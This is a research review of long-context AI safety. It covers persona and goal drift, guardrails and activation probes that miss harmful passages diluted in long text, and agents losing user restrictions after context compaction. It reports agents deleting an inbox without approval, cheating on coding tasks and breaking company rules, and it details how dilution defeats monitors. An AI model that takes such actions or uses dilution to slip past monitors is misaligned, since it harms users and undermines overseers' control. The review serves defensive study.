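Persona drift is a change in the character a model presents over a conversation. Bing's habit of copying a user's tone was an early example. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar change in models playing customers of a shop or an airline. Each customer had a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and a fixed character, such as vague or attentive to detail. At every turn, another model scored the customer from 1 to 5 on how well it stayed in character, pursued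 its goal and fitted the conversation.

These scores stayed level or rose slightly over about ten turns, so the customers didn't drift further from their roles as the conversation went on. But the scores were low, averaging between 2.7 and 2.9 for the three models, so the customers didn't play their roles well at any point.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They measure it by comparing the tested model with GPT-4.1, which serves as a reference for how a model should pursue the goal. At turn t, both models receive the same conversation and assign probabilities to what comes next. The drift D(t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure that is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. Dongre and colleagues describe its change from one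 turn to the next as

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic tendency to move up or down from the current level, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. In the simplest case, g(D) = a + bD. If b is negative, large drift tends to shrink, and drift stops changing on average at the equilibrium D* = −a/b.

Suppose a = 5 and b = −0.5, with no noise or reminders. Drift that starts at zero rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, approaching an equilibrium of 10. The gap to 10 halves each turn, so after eight turns it is only 0.04. If real conversations worked like this, and a and b stayed the same, a tester could run eight turns and predict drift at the thousandth. That would be an unusually good case for size extrapolation. But a and b might change, because the thousandth turn comes after far more text and may involve a different subject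 or a more determined user.

To estimate a and b, Dongre and colleagues asked models to rewrite a passage over eight turns. The rules were to use exactly three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words. The user kept requesting less formal writing, asking first for a slightly more conversational style and then for a personal anecdote. In some conversations, the researchers repeated the rules at turns 3 and 6.

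| Model | b, no reminders | Equilibrium, no reminders | b, with reminders | Equilibrium, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Every b is negative, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a force that pulls the model back towards equilibrium, but pure noise would also make b negative. If there were no such force, and drift were always 15 plus a random amount unrelated to the previous turn, drift would fall by 3 on average after a turn at 18 and rise by 3 on average after a turn at 12. The slope b would then be exactly −1, close to what the researchers found for Llama 70B and for GPT-4.1 without reminders.

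One of the fitted values contradicts the theory. In the simple model, each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + b. For Llama 8B with reminders, that factor is −1.44, so drift would swing back and forth across the equilibrium and get further away each time. Eight turns provide only seven changes to fit, so the most likely explanation is an unreliable estimate. The data do show that drift had no strong upward trend over eight turns, which is evidence against the view that it always accumulates, but they don't establish what would happen over eighty turns.

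The measure could also miss drift that GPT-4.1 and the tested model share. Both receive the same growing conversation, so if they drifted from the goal in the same way, the divergence between them would stay flat. Dongre and colleagues reduce this risk by using a separate judge and by checking that GPT-4.1 changed little over ten turns.

Reminders seem to help overall, but the evidence is stronger in the customer conversations than in the rewriting task. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average drift by 6% to 12% in the three models and raised the judge's scores by 16% to 27%. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for two models but slightly raised it for Llama 70B.

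### Do the two findings conflict?

Salmani and Lewis saw safety collapse within six replies, while Dongre and colleagues saw little change over eight to ten turns. Length can't explain the difference, because both studies covered the range in which the collapse happened. In the second study, nobody tried to talk the customers out of their goals. The rewriting task did include a user who pushed against the rules, but those rules concerned style, and giving way on tone is much less serious than explaining how to build a weapon.

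The equilibrium model can fit both results. A user who pushes equally hard at every turn adds a constant u to a, which moves the equilibrium to −(a + u)/b. In the earlier example, with a = 5 and b = −0.5, a push of 5 raises the equilibrium from 10 to 20. Drift still levels off, but the level it reaches may be unacceptable. The share of safe replies has to level off eventually in any case, since it can't go below zero.

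But a fixed equilibrium doesn't fit the long conversations very well. On the medical prompt, Llama went from 100% safe replies to 43% at the sixth reply and 22% at the fifty-first. If 22% were the equilibrium and the gap shrank by the same proportion with each reply, the rate would have come within a point of 22% by the twentieth reply and stayed there. But Salmani and Lewis describe assistant safety as declining further near the end of the conversation. Safety seems to keep falling more slowly after the first rapid drop.

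The model's own concessions could be that slower process, if each one raises the level the conversation is heading towards. Researchers could test this by replacing the assistant's unsafe replies in a long conversation with refusals and checking whether the next reply becomes safer. If it does, a system that detects the first unsafe reply and removes it from the history might prevent many of the later ones.

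How much a short test reveals depends on the shape of the decline. If behaviour changes quickly and then levels off, six or ten turns show most of the change. If it follows the S-shaped curve of in-context learning, a model with a strong tendency to refuse may give way only after the test has ended. The three open models were closer to the first pattern, but they were also fairly easy to wear down. If a commercial model holds firm for ten turns, the test can't show whether its safety is high and stable or whether it is still on the flat early part of the S-curve.

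Reminders might also help against a persistent user, but Dongre and colleagues tested them only on style rules and shopping goals. OpenAI's safety summaries are a kind of reminder, since they show the model earlier warning signs again. OpenAI reports that in tests spanning several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use the information in the summaries more carefully, so the figures don't show how much the summaries would help without that training.

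## Do guardrails and probes still detect harm in long text?

Developers often add a second system that checks what users send and what the model writes, in case the model fails to refuse. A guardrail is a separate model that reads a text and labels it safe or unsafe. Most guardrails are language models with a few billion parameters, trained on labelled examples. They score each label and choose the one with the higher score. A probe is a much smaller classifier that uses the activations the main model has already computed instead of reading the text. It turns them into a single number, and the system flags the text if that number exceeds a threshold.

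Developers usually build guardrails and probes using short text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) took its harmful passages from 17 public safety benchmarks, whose average prompt lengths range from 8 to 182 words. Probes are hard to train on long text because the activations for one token are often thousands of numbers, so a set of million-token examples takes too much memory to load in the ordinary way.

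### Guardrails on texts of up to 32,768 words

Chen, Wu and Hu hid a short passage, either safe or unsafe, in Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 guardrails, two of them in both a strict and a loose mode, which gives 15 sets of results. Between the shortest and longest texts, the share of unsafe texts that the guardrails flagged (unsafe recall) fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe texts they let through (safe recall) changed by about one point.

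| Guardrail | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 77.8% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 85.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 98.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 56.9% |

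The losses ranged from 15 points for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard to 86 for WildGuard. At 256 words WildGuard had the higher recall of the two, so a company choosing between them on the short test could have picked the one that caught almost nothing in long text. The short test otherwise predicted the order of results fairly well. Of the 105 pairs of results, 85 kept the same order from the shortest texts to the longest, and half of the 20 reversals involved WildGuard.

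WildGuard may be better at telling harmful text from harmless text than its score suggests. On the longest texts, about 40% of its outputs didn't follow the required format, and Chen, Wu and Hu counted them all as wrong. A company that blocks every text its guardrail fails to label would catch more harm than the table suggests, with about the same number of false alarms.

Six of the guardrails also lost between 33 and 41 points on average when the filler was real chatbot conversations, computer code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia text. Guardrails found unsafe passages more easily at the start or end of a prompt than in the middle, and this advantage grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. Filler on the same subject as the passage raised recall by about 2 to 4 points. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, relevant documents made models respond less safely, so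 the same document might make a model less safe while making the harm slightly easier for a guardrail to spot.

### Is it dilution or length?

Adding harmless text lengthens the input and also shrinks the harmful passage's share of it. To separate these effects, Chen, Wu and Hu made a second set of texts filled entirely with repetitions of the unsafe passage.

| Text | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Fall |
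|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe passage in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| The unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

If the two effects simply add up, length accounts for about 18 of the 51 points and dilution for the other 33. The split is approximate because a text that repeats one paragraph hundreds of times is unusual, which might cause extra failures. Each repetition also gives the guardrail another chance to detect the harm, which might hide some of the effect of length. Chen, Wu and Hu suggest that the 18 points reflect factors such as limited context windows and positions beyond those the guardrails were trained on.

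These guardrails behaved roughly like rule B, the filter that flags a text only when enough of its sentences are harmful. Recall was 73.7% in prompts where the unsafe passage made up at least half of the text, and 31.7% where it made up less than 0.5%.

### From attention to decision

Chen, Wu and Hu then looked inside six of the guardrails. They measured how much attention the unsafe passage received from the position where the guardrail produces its label. Between the shortest and longest texts, this fell by a factor of between 3 and 5. The texts had grown 128-fold, so attention spread evenly over the words would have fallen much further. The guardrails could still pick out the passage, but less strongly. (This is the dilution that Veličković and colleagues proved must eventually affect any head that attends to the whole input.)

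A guardrail flags a text when the margin, the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe", is positive. On the longest texts, the average margin was smaller in all six guardrails, and in several the margin was often negative. When the unsafe passage filled the whole text, attention to it did not fall and most margins stayed about the same.

Across the 48 combinations of guardrail and length, the margin tended to be smaller when the guardrail attended less to the passage, and recall tended to be lower when the margin was smaller. Both relationships held after controlling for length (partial correlations of 0.65 and 0.83). Correlations can't show that attention causes the failures, so Chen, Wu and Hu also changed what the guardrails could attend to.

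On texts of 8,192 words or more, the six guardrails caught 47.8% of unsafe passages, and 70.2% when all the filler was hidden. With the passage hidden and an equal amount of filler left visible, they still flagged 24.0% of the texts, so they probably flagged some of the original 47.8% without detecting the passage. In a second experiment, Chen, Wu and Hu multiplied the attention to the passage by eight in the 5% of heads that were best at picking it out. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Weak attention in those heads is therefore one cause of the failure, but strengthening it raised recall by less than a third as much as hiding the filler did.

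### Averages and maximums in probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short inputs only, then tested them on prompts approaching a million tokens, in which software code surrounded the request.

A probe has to combine evidence from many tokens into one score, and the simplest way is to average:

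score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is a list of learned weights and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a request has 50 tokens that score 10 each, all other tokens score 0, and the threshold is 1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2.5 and the probe raises a flag. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about 0.0006 and it doesn't. An attention probe gives suspicious tokens more weight, which delays dilution but doesn't prevent it, because softmax gives every token some weight.

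The MultiMax probe gives each token several scores, takes the highest value of each score across the prompt, and adds these together. Because it uses maximums, harmless text can't dilute a high score. But a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to produce one. If one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold by chance, the probability of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

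The rolling-means probe combines the two ideas by taking a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens, then using the highest of these averages. A single odd token is less likely to trigger it, and text outside a window doesn't affect that window's average.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
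| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-means probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A test on short attacks would hardly distinguish these detectors. Short harmless prompts wouldn't reveal the problem with the 20-head MultiMax probe either, since it flagged only 1.1% of them. (The paper says that attention probes flag too much on long inputs, but its own figures show the opposite error.)

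Training on long inputs fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The rolling-means probe did nearly as well without long training examples. So did a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. The AlphaEvolve probe is weaker evidence that training on short inputs is enough, because AlphaEvolve used some long inputs to decide which versions to keep.

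The new designs fixed the failures caused by length, but not those caused by other differences between training and use. The rolling-means probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need varied training data as well as a good design. Their training data included 1,928 short attacks but only 41 conversations that turned into attacks, which may be one reason the probe missed attacks in conversations.

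### Can a different threshold repair the loss?

Unsafe recall can fall because a classifier no longer distinguishes harmful texts from harmless ones, or because its scores for all long texts drift towards "safe". Drift is easy to correct with a lower threshold for long texts. Chen, Wu and Hu measured margins only for unsafe texts, so their results don't rule out drift. In 11 of their 15 sets of results, safe recall rose as unsafe recall fell, as drift would cause.

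*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested kNNGuard, a classifier that stores the activations of 100 labelled examples and scores a new text by the labels of the stored examples nearest to it. For harmful content, its AUROC fell from 0.74 on texts of up to 256 tokens to 0.55 on texts of more than 1,000. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a random unsafe text a higher score than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. A new threshold could not have repaired the drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

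Much of the loss came from the stored examples, which were all short. Activations change as a text gets longer, so a long text resembled none of the examples closely. With longer examples, AUROC on long texts rose to 0.72. When Ronchetti also scored the text at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores, AUROC rose to 0.83. The language model stayed the same, so its activations still contained the information about harm.

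### What chunking costs

The most direct remedy for dilution is to split a text into chunks, run the guardrail on each one, and flag the whole text if it flags any chunk. Chen, Wu and Hu tried this with six guardrails, using chunks of 64 to 512 words depending on the text's length. At 32,768 words, chunking raised F1 from 40 to 79, where F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful texts flagged with the share of flags that are correct. Chunking also raised detection of many-shot jailbreaks, which are long prompts full of examples of compliance, from 74% to 100%. On the longest texts, the guardrails processed 2.9 times as many tokens with chunking as without it.

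The more serious cost is false alarms. If a guardrail wrongly flags a share a of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a text of n chunks is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, it has a 47% chance of raising a false alarm on a harmless text of 64 chunks. On safe texts of 32,768 words, the six guardrails raised false alarms 35% of the time when the text was split into 64 chunks and 75% of the time when it was split into 512, compared with about 16% when they read it whole. False alarms might be more common on ordinary documents, because Chen, Wu and Hu had removed from the filler every passage that any of a group of guardrails flagged. To keep false alarms at 1% over 64 chunks, a guardrail could flag only about one harmless chunk in 6,400. A threshold strict enough for that would also miss more harm.

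Chunking works only if at least one chunk looks harmful by itself. That would usually be the case in LongGuard, where each unsafe passage was self-contained. Chunking would probably miss the kind of request that Fu and colleagues studied, in which the harmful purpose is clear only when several passages are read together. Ronchetti saw a similar failure on a different task, checking whether an answer at the end of a document agreed with the document. Scoring at every 256th token lowered AUROC from 0.61 to 0.56, because most of those positions came before the answer.

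Sharpening the attention of the most selective heads avoids this problem because the guardrail still reads the whole text. Across all lengths, Chen, Wu and Hu measured false alarms on 22% of safe texts with sharpening, 29% with chunking and 17% with neither. But at 32,768 words, the best single sharpening setting raised F1 only to 56, while the best single chunk size raised it to 78. Sharpening also requires access to the guardrail's internals.

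Another option is to use a probe for the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, one such combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The language model can only catch an attack the probe would miss if the probe's score for it is uncertain. A probe that averages over a million tokens might confidently score an attack as harmless, and the attack would then not be sent to the language model.

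### When the judge loses recall

Researchers also use guardrails and other language models to grade safety tests. If the judge misses more harm in long outputs, a long test can make a model look safer than it is. The share of outputs that the judge flags is

flagged = u × r + (1 − u) × f

where u is the true share of unsafe outputs, r is the judge's unsafe recall and f is the share of safe outputs it wrongly flags.

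Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are unsafe at every length and f is 10%. If r falls from 76% to 25%, as it did on average with harmless filler in LongGuard, the judge flags 23% of the short outputs and 13% of the long ones. The model appears safer on long outputs, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Even if the true rate doubled to 40% on long outputs, the judge would flag only 16% of them.

This kind of error could affect Salmani and Lewis's results, since they graded long conversations with Llama Guard. If Llama Guard missed more harm in later replies, safety fell further than they reported. Their conversations contained much more harmful text than LongGuard's filler did, so its recall probably fell less. Monitors can also raise false alarms. In agent runs of more than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than malicious ones, according to *Paranoid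 Monitors*.

Tests of automatic judges have mostly used short outputs too. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier benchmarks whose outputs average between 94 and 446 tokens. The paper's own benchmark has outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens and tests judgements of quality and correctness, not safety. The best judge averaged 67% accuracy against the reference judgements. Accuracy generally fell with length on only three of the six datasets, so testers can't apply one standard correction for length. Some judges also refused to score texts about criminal law, which would be a serious problem in a judge of harmful content.

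A tester who knows r and f for long outputs can solve the equation for the true rate:

u = (flagged − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this gives (13 − 10) / (25 − 10), or 20%, which is correct. But when recall is this low, a small error in r can change the estimate a lot. If r were 20% instead of 25%, the same 13% would imply that 30% of the outputs were unsafe. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that includes both of the judge's rates in the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs. Testers could group outputs by length, but people would first have to label a sample of the long ones, because using rates measured on short outputs would not correct the error.

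## Do agents keep their goals and restrictions over long runs?

An agent usually gets its instructions once, at the start of a run. Some set a goal, such as finding the cheapest supplier, and others restrict how the agent may pursue it, such as by requiring it to ask before placing an order. The context then fills with search results, error messages and the agent's own earlier actions, and the user may not be there to repeat the instructions.

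### A simulated investment fund

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal its user or developer gave it. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures it in a simulated investment fund. The agent manages the fund, and its system prompt sets a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owns. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives new prices and uses tools to buy and sell shares. Every stock serves either this goal or a competing one, such as profit, so the trades show which goal the agent is following.

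The simulation pressures the agent to change course with emails from unhappy investors, news articles about more successful competitors, and distracting technical questions. None of these includes an instruction to change goals. If the agent starts to drift anyway, it receives articles that praise the new direction.

In a harder version, the agent has to switch goals by itself. The system prompt tells it to pursue profit temporarily and return to cutting emissions once the fund reaches a certain size. By then, the context contains up to 64 quarters of profit-seeking, and more than 95% of the portfolio is in stocks that are wrong for the emissions goal.

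Arike and colleagues compare each test run with a baseline run, in which the same agent starts with no shares and faces no pressure. They calculate two scores between 0 and 1, and count negative values as zero:

drift by action = share of the budget spent on the right stocks in the baseline − the same share in the test

drift by inaction = share of the final portfolio in the wrong stocks in the test − the same share in the baseline

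If an agent spends 80% of its budget on the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift by action is 0.2. An agent that buys only the right stocks but never sells the wrong ones has no drift by action but high drift by inaction.

Under pressure alone, drift depended heavily on how the goal was worded. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, drift by action in the four models ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal. Adding sentences that called the stated goal the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

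Arike and colleagues used this stronger wording in all the goal-switching runs, but three of the four models still drifted substantially. GPT-4o mini did so after a profit phase of only 16 steps, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift by action in 240 runs, some of which had a 64-step profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens, and very little by inaction. But Sonnet had been one of the two models that drifted most when the profit goal was plainly worded, so its ranking depended heavily on the set-up.

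Agents consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. After a long profit phase, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku kept buying the right stocks but left more and more of the old ones unsold.

### The length of a history and its content

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, which could be because the system prompt was further away or because of what the history contained. To test the effect of distance, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. The models then drifted much less on almost every measure, so distance alone can't explain most of the drift.

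Arike and colleagues then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, to test whether agents copy the pattern of their earlier replies. Drift rose with the number of random replies. But an agent that copies gibberish can't call its trading tools, and the scoring counts that as complete drift, so the experiment shows that agents imitate their histories, not that they adopt another goal. The researchers call the result suggestive.

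*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same simulation. When they pursued profit under pressure for 30 steps, all of them showed no drift or almost none. Each model then took over a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and continued it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

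Both histories lasted 30 steps, so the difference must come mainly from their content. That content included the portfolio, so a model that took over had to sell what GPT-4o mini had bought as well as ignore its example. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt also stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. All the models continued the same GPT-4o mini run, and a different run might have given different results.

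Length still matters if a longer history contains more bad examples. Menon and colleagues also had models take over goal-switching runs from GPT-4o mini. After a temporary phase of 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reached zero drift within ten steps, but after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. This fits the Bayesian account of in-context learning.

A long, consistent history may also make an agent slow to follow a legitimate change of instructions. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

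The effect of a bad history also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure favoured the sickest patients instead. When models took over from GPT-4o mini there, most of them recovered. (Many people would want an agent to abandon that goal, so low drift isn't always a sign of safety.)

### Restrictions that fade while still in the context

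Both studies tested goals, which the agent works on at every step, whereas a restriction may not come up for hours. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested restrictions by having 12 models debug a simulated web service. In the second turn, each model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including the incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. Between 3 and 23 turns later, Gamage asked for a long report and checked it against the rules.

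Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the same ban fell from 60% at turn 5 to 10% at turn 25. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in 178 trials of this kind.

Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements persist, possibly because a model's own replies reinforce only the requirements, but the results support a narrower conclusion. Gamage has rule-by-rule data for only four models, and most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points. Mistral also broke a ban on code blocks more often in later turns, but compliance with the other prohibitions mostly stayed above 90%. Qwen followed one of the requirements, ending each reply with a fixed tag, less than half the time at every depth. Gamage used formatting rules because a program can check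 them, and leaves open whether a rule such as "never reveal a password" would fade at the same rate.

### What compaction does

Once a run outgrows the context window, the software that runs the agent has to remove something. The usual method is compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a summary so that work can continue. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the standard version:

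1. After each step, the software compares the length of the context with a threshold, usually 90% to 95% of the window.
2. When the context reaches the threshold, the software asks the model to summarise its work so far.
3. The software discards the old context and starts a new one with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The agent works from the summary until the context fills up again. The next summary is then partly a summary of the last one.

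Suppose a user writes "tidy up the test files, but don't touch the payments folder". After compaction, the agent can look at the files to see what it has already tidied, but nothing in them records that the payments folder is off limits. If the summary omits that restriction, the agent can't recover it, and later summaries will omit it too.

Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, believes that something like this happened to her in February 2026. She asked her agent, which ran on the open-source software OpenClaw, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026), in Fortune, reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox. Yue had tried the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. In her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces,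 she writes that the real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", and that this made the agent lose her instruction.

This diagnosis is Yue's own, and she was not sure of all of it. Before the incident, she had tried to delete every instruction that told the agent to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out. If compaction was the cause, more trials on the small inbox could not have revealed it, because compaction never happened there.

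### A controlled version of the inbox case

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b. The agent reviewed a simulated inbox under the same kind of instruction. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it and sent the agent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. Based on the reported counts, it did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the restriction (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

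Losing the restriction may not be the only reason the agent deleted emails. When Wang and colleagues repeated the restriction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session they describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which repeating the restriction might not fully correct. The "continue" message could also have contributed, since the agent received it only after compaction.

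### How often restrictions survive

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different restrictions into contexts of about 100,000 tokens and checked whether they appeared in the summary. On average, only 17% did. Some of these contexts were more than a hundred separate chats joined together, where a restriction from the first chat is easy to overlook. But in research runs that were already long without being joined, only about 5% of restrictions survived on average.

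Fewer restrictions survived when the model had more text to summarise. In one set of agent runs, about 90% survived with contexts of 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, none of the five methods compared on the same material kept more than 38%, regardless of how Wang and colleagues worded the restriction. A developer who tests compaction only on short contexts could therefore greatly overestimate how well it preserves restrictions.

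Most of the summaries in that study came from fairly small open models. Salle and colleagues used stronger models on the task of rebuilding an existing program from scratch. The user's first message set three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. The summarising instructions told the model to preserve the user's constraints, but on average the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

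GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary on average, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold, so they may account for most of the later summaries. Some of the apparent increase in omissions over a run may therefore reflect differences between the models.

In real coding sessions, restrictions survived more often. Salle and colleagues found 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction in 44 Claude Code sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them, but it lost 37% of the constraints on what to leave alone, compared with 6% of those describing a feature to build. Salle and colleagues suggest that models summarise what they need to continue the task. An agent can continue without knowing what it must not do.

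Ability tests can miss this loss. Raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference to how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did their tasks, even though a lower threshold means more compactions and more chances to lose a rule.

### What agents do once a rule has gone

A missing rule does harm only if the agent would otherwise have followed it. In the program-rebuilding runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests more directly how losing a rule affects behaviour. In each run, the agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and does some unrelated work. It then gets a request that it can carry out only by breaking the rule. The table gives the share of 27 runs in which each model broke it.

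| Model | Rule still in context | After one compaction | No rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |

No model broke a rule that was still in its context, which is good evidence that recent models obey clear restrictions they can see. But a test that never triggers compaction would give all seven models the same perfect score. (DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than with no rule at all, but with 27 runs per figure this could be chance.)

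The quality of the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of company-specific rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen also had three other models judge whether each of 81 compacted contexts still contained the rule. By majority vote, 18 did, and the agent broke the rule in none of them. It broke the rule in 40% of the 63 that didn't.

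Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A model learns those norms in training and they are encoded in its weights, so a summary can't delete them. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep restrictions that exist only in its context.

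Chen's runs were much shorter than most that need compaction, and the summaries were deliberately brief. When the summary limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

### Remedies

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that compaction loses rules by rewriting the context rather than by shortening it. As evidence, it cites a finding that agents solved as many coding tasks when the software replaced old tool outputs with placeholders as when a model summarised them. But that finding only covers task success, and Salle and colleagues point out that both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose the rules in it.

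Agents can also lose rules when software shortens their history by deleting text rather than rewriting it. In Chen's tests, agents broke the rule in 38% of runs when the software kept only the most recent text, and in 26% when a model wrote a summary. They never broke it when the software always kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule. The most direct remedy is therefore to keep the rule in text that the software never discards or rewrites.

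| Remedy | Failures without it | Failures with it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the rule once after compaction (Wang and colleagues) | 30% | 13% | A session with unapproved deletions |
| Have a second model keep a separate list of rules (Wang and colleagues) | About 46% | 4% to 7% | Choosing the wrong one of two actions |
| Put the exact rule back after every compaction (Chen) | 30% | 0% | A prohibited action |
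| Put the rule in a system message that compaction leaves alone (Chen) | 40% | 0% | A prohibited action |

Wang and colleagues made the separate list by having a small model copy any restrictions from each user message, and the software then added the list to every summary. This worked much better than telling the summarising model to look out for restrictions, a method that kept fewer than 40% of them in the long chats. In Chen's tests, putting the exact rule back took about 47 tokens and didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was just somewhere in the context.

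These methods depend on finding the rule, and they can't protect one that a user only implied. A list that only grows could also preserve restrictions that the user has since lifted. Developers can also train models to retain instructions over long runs, as OpenAI has done.

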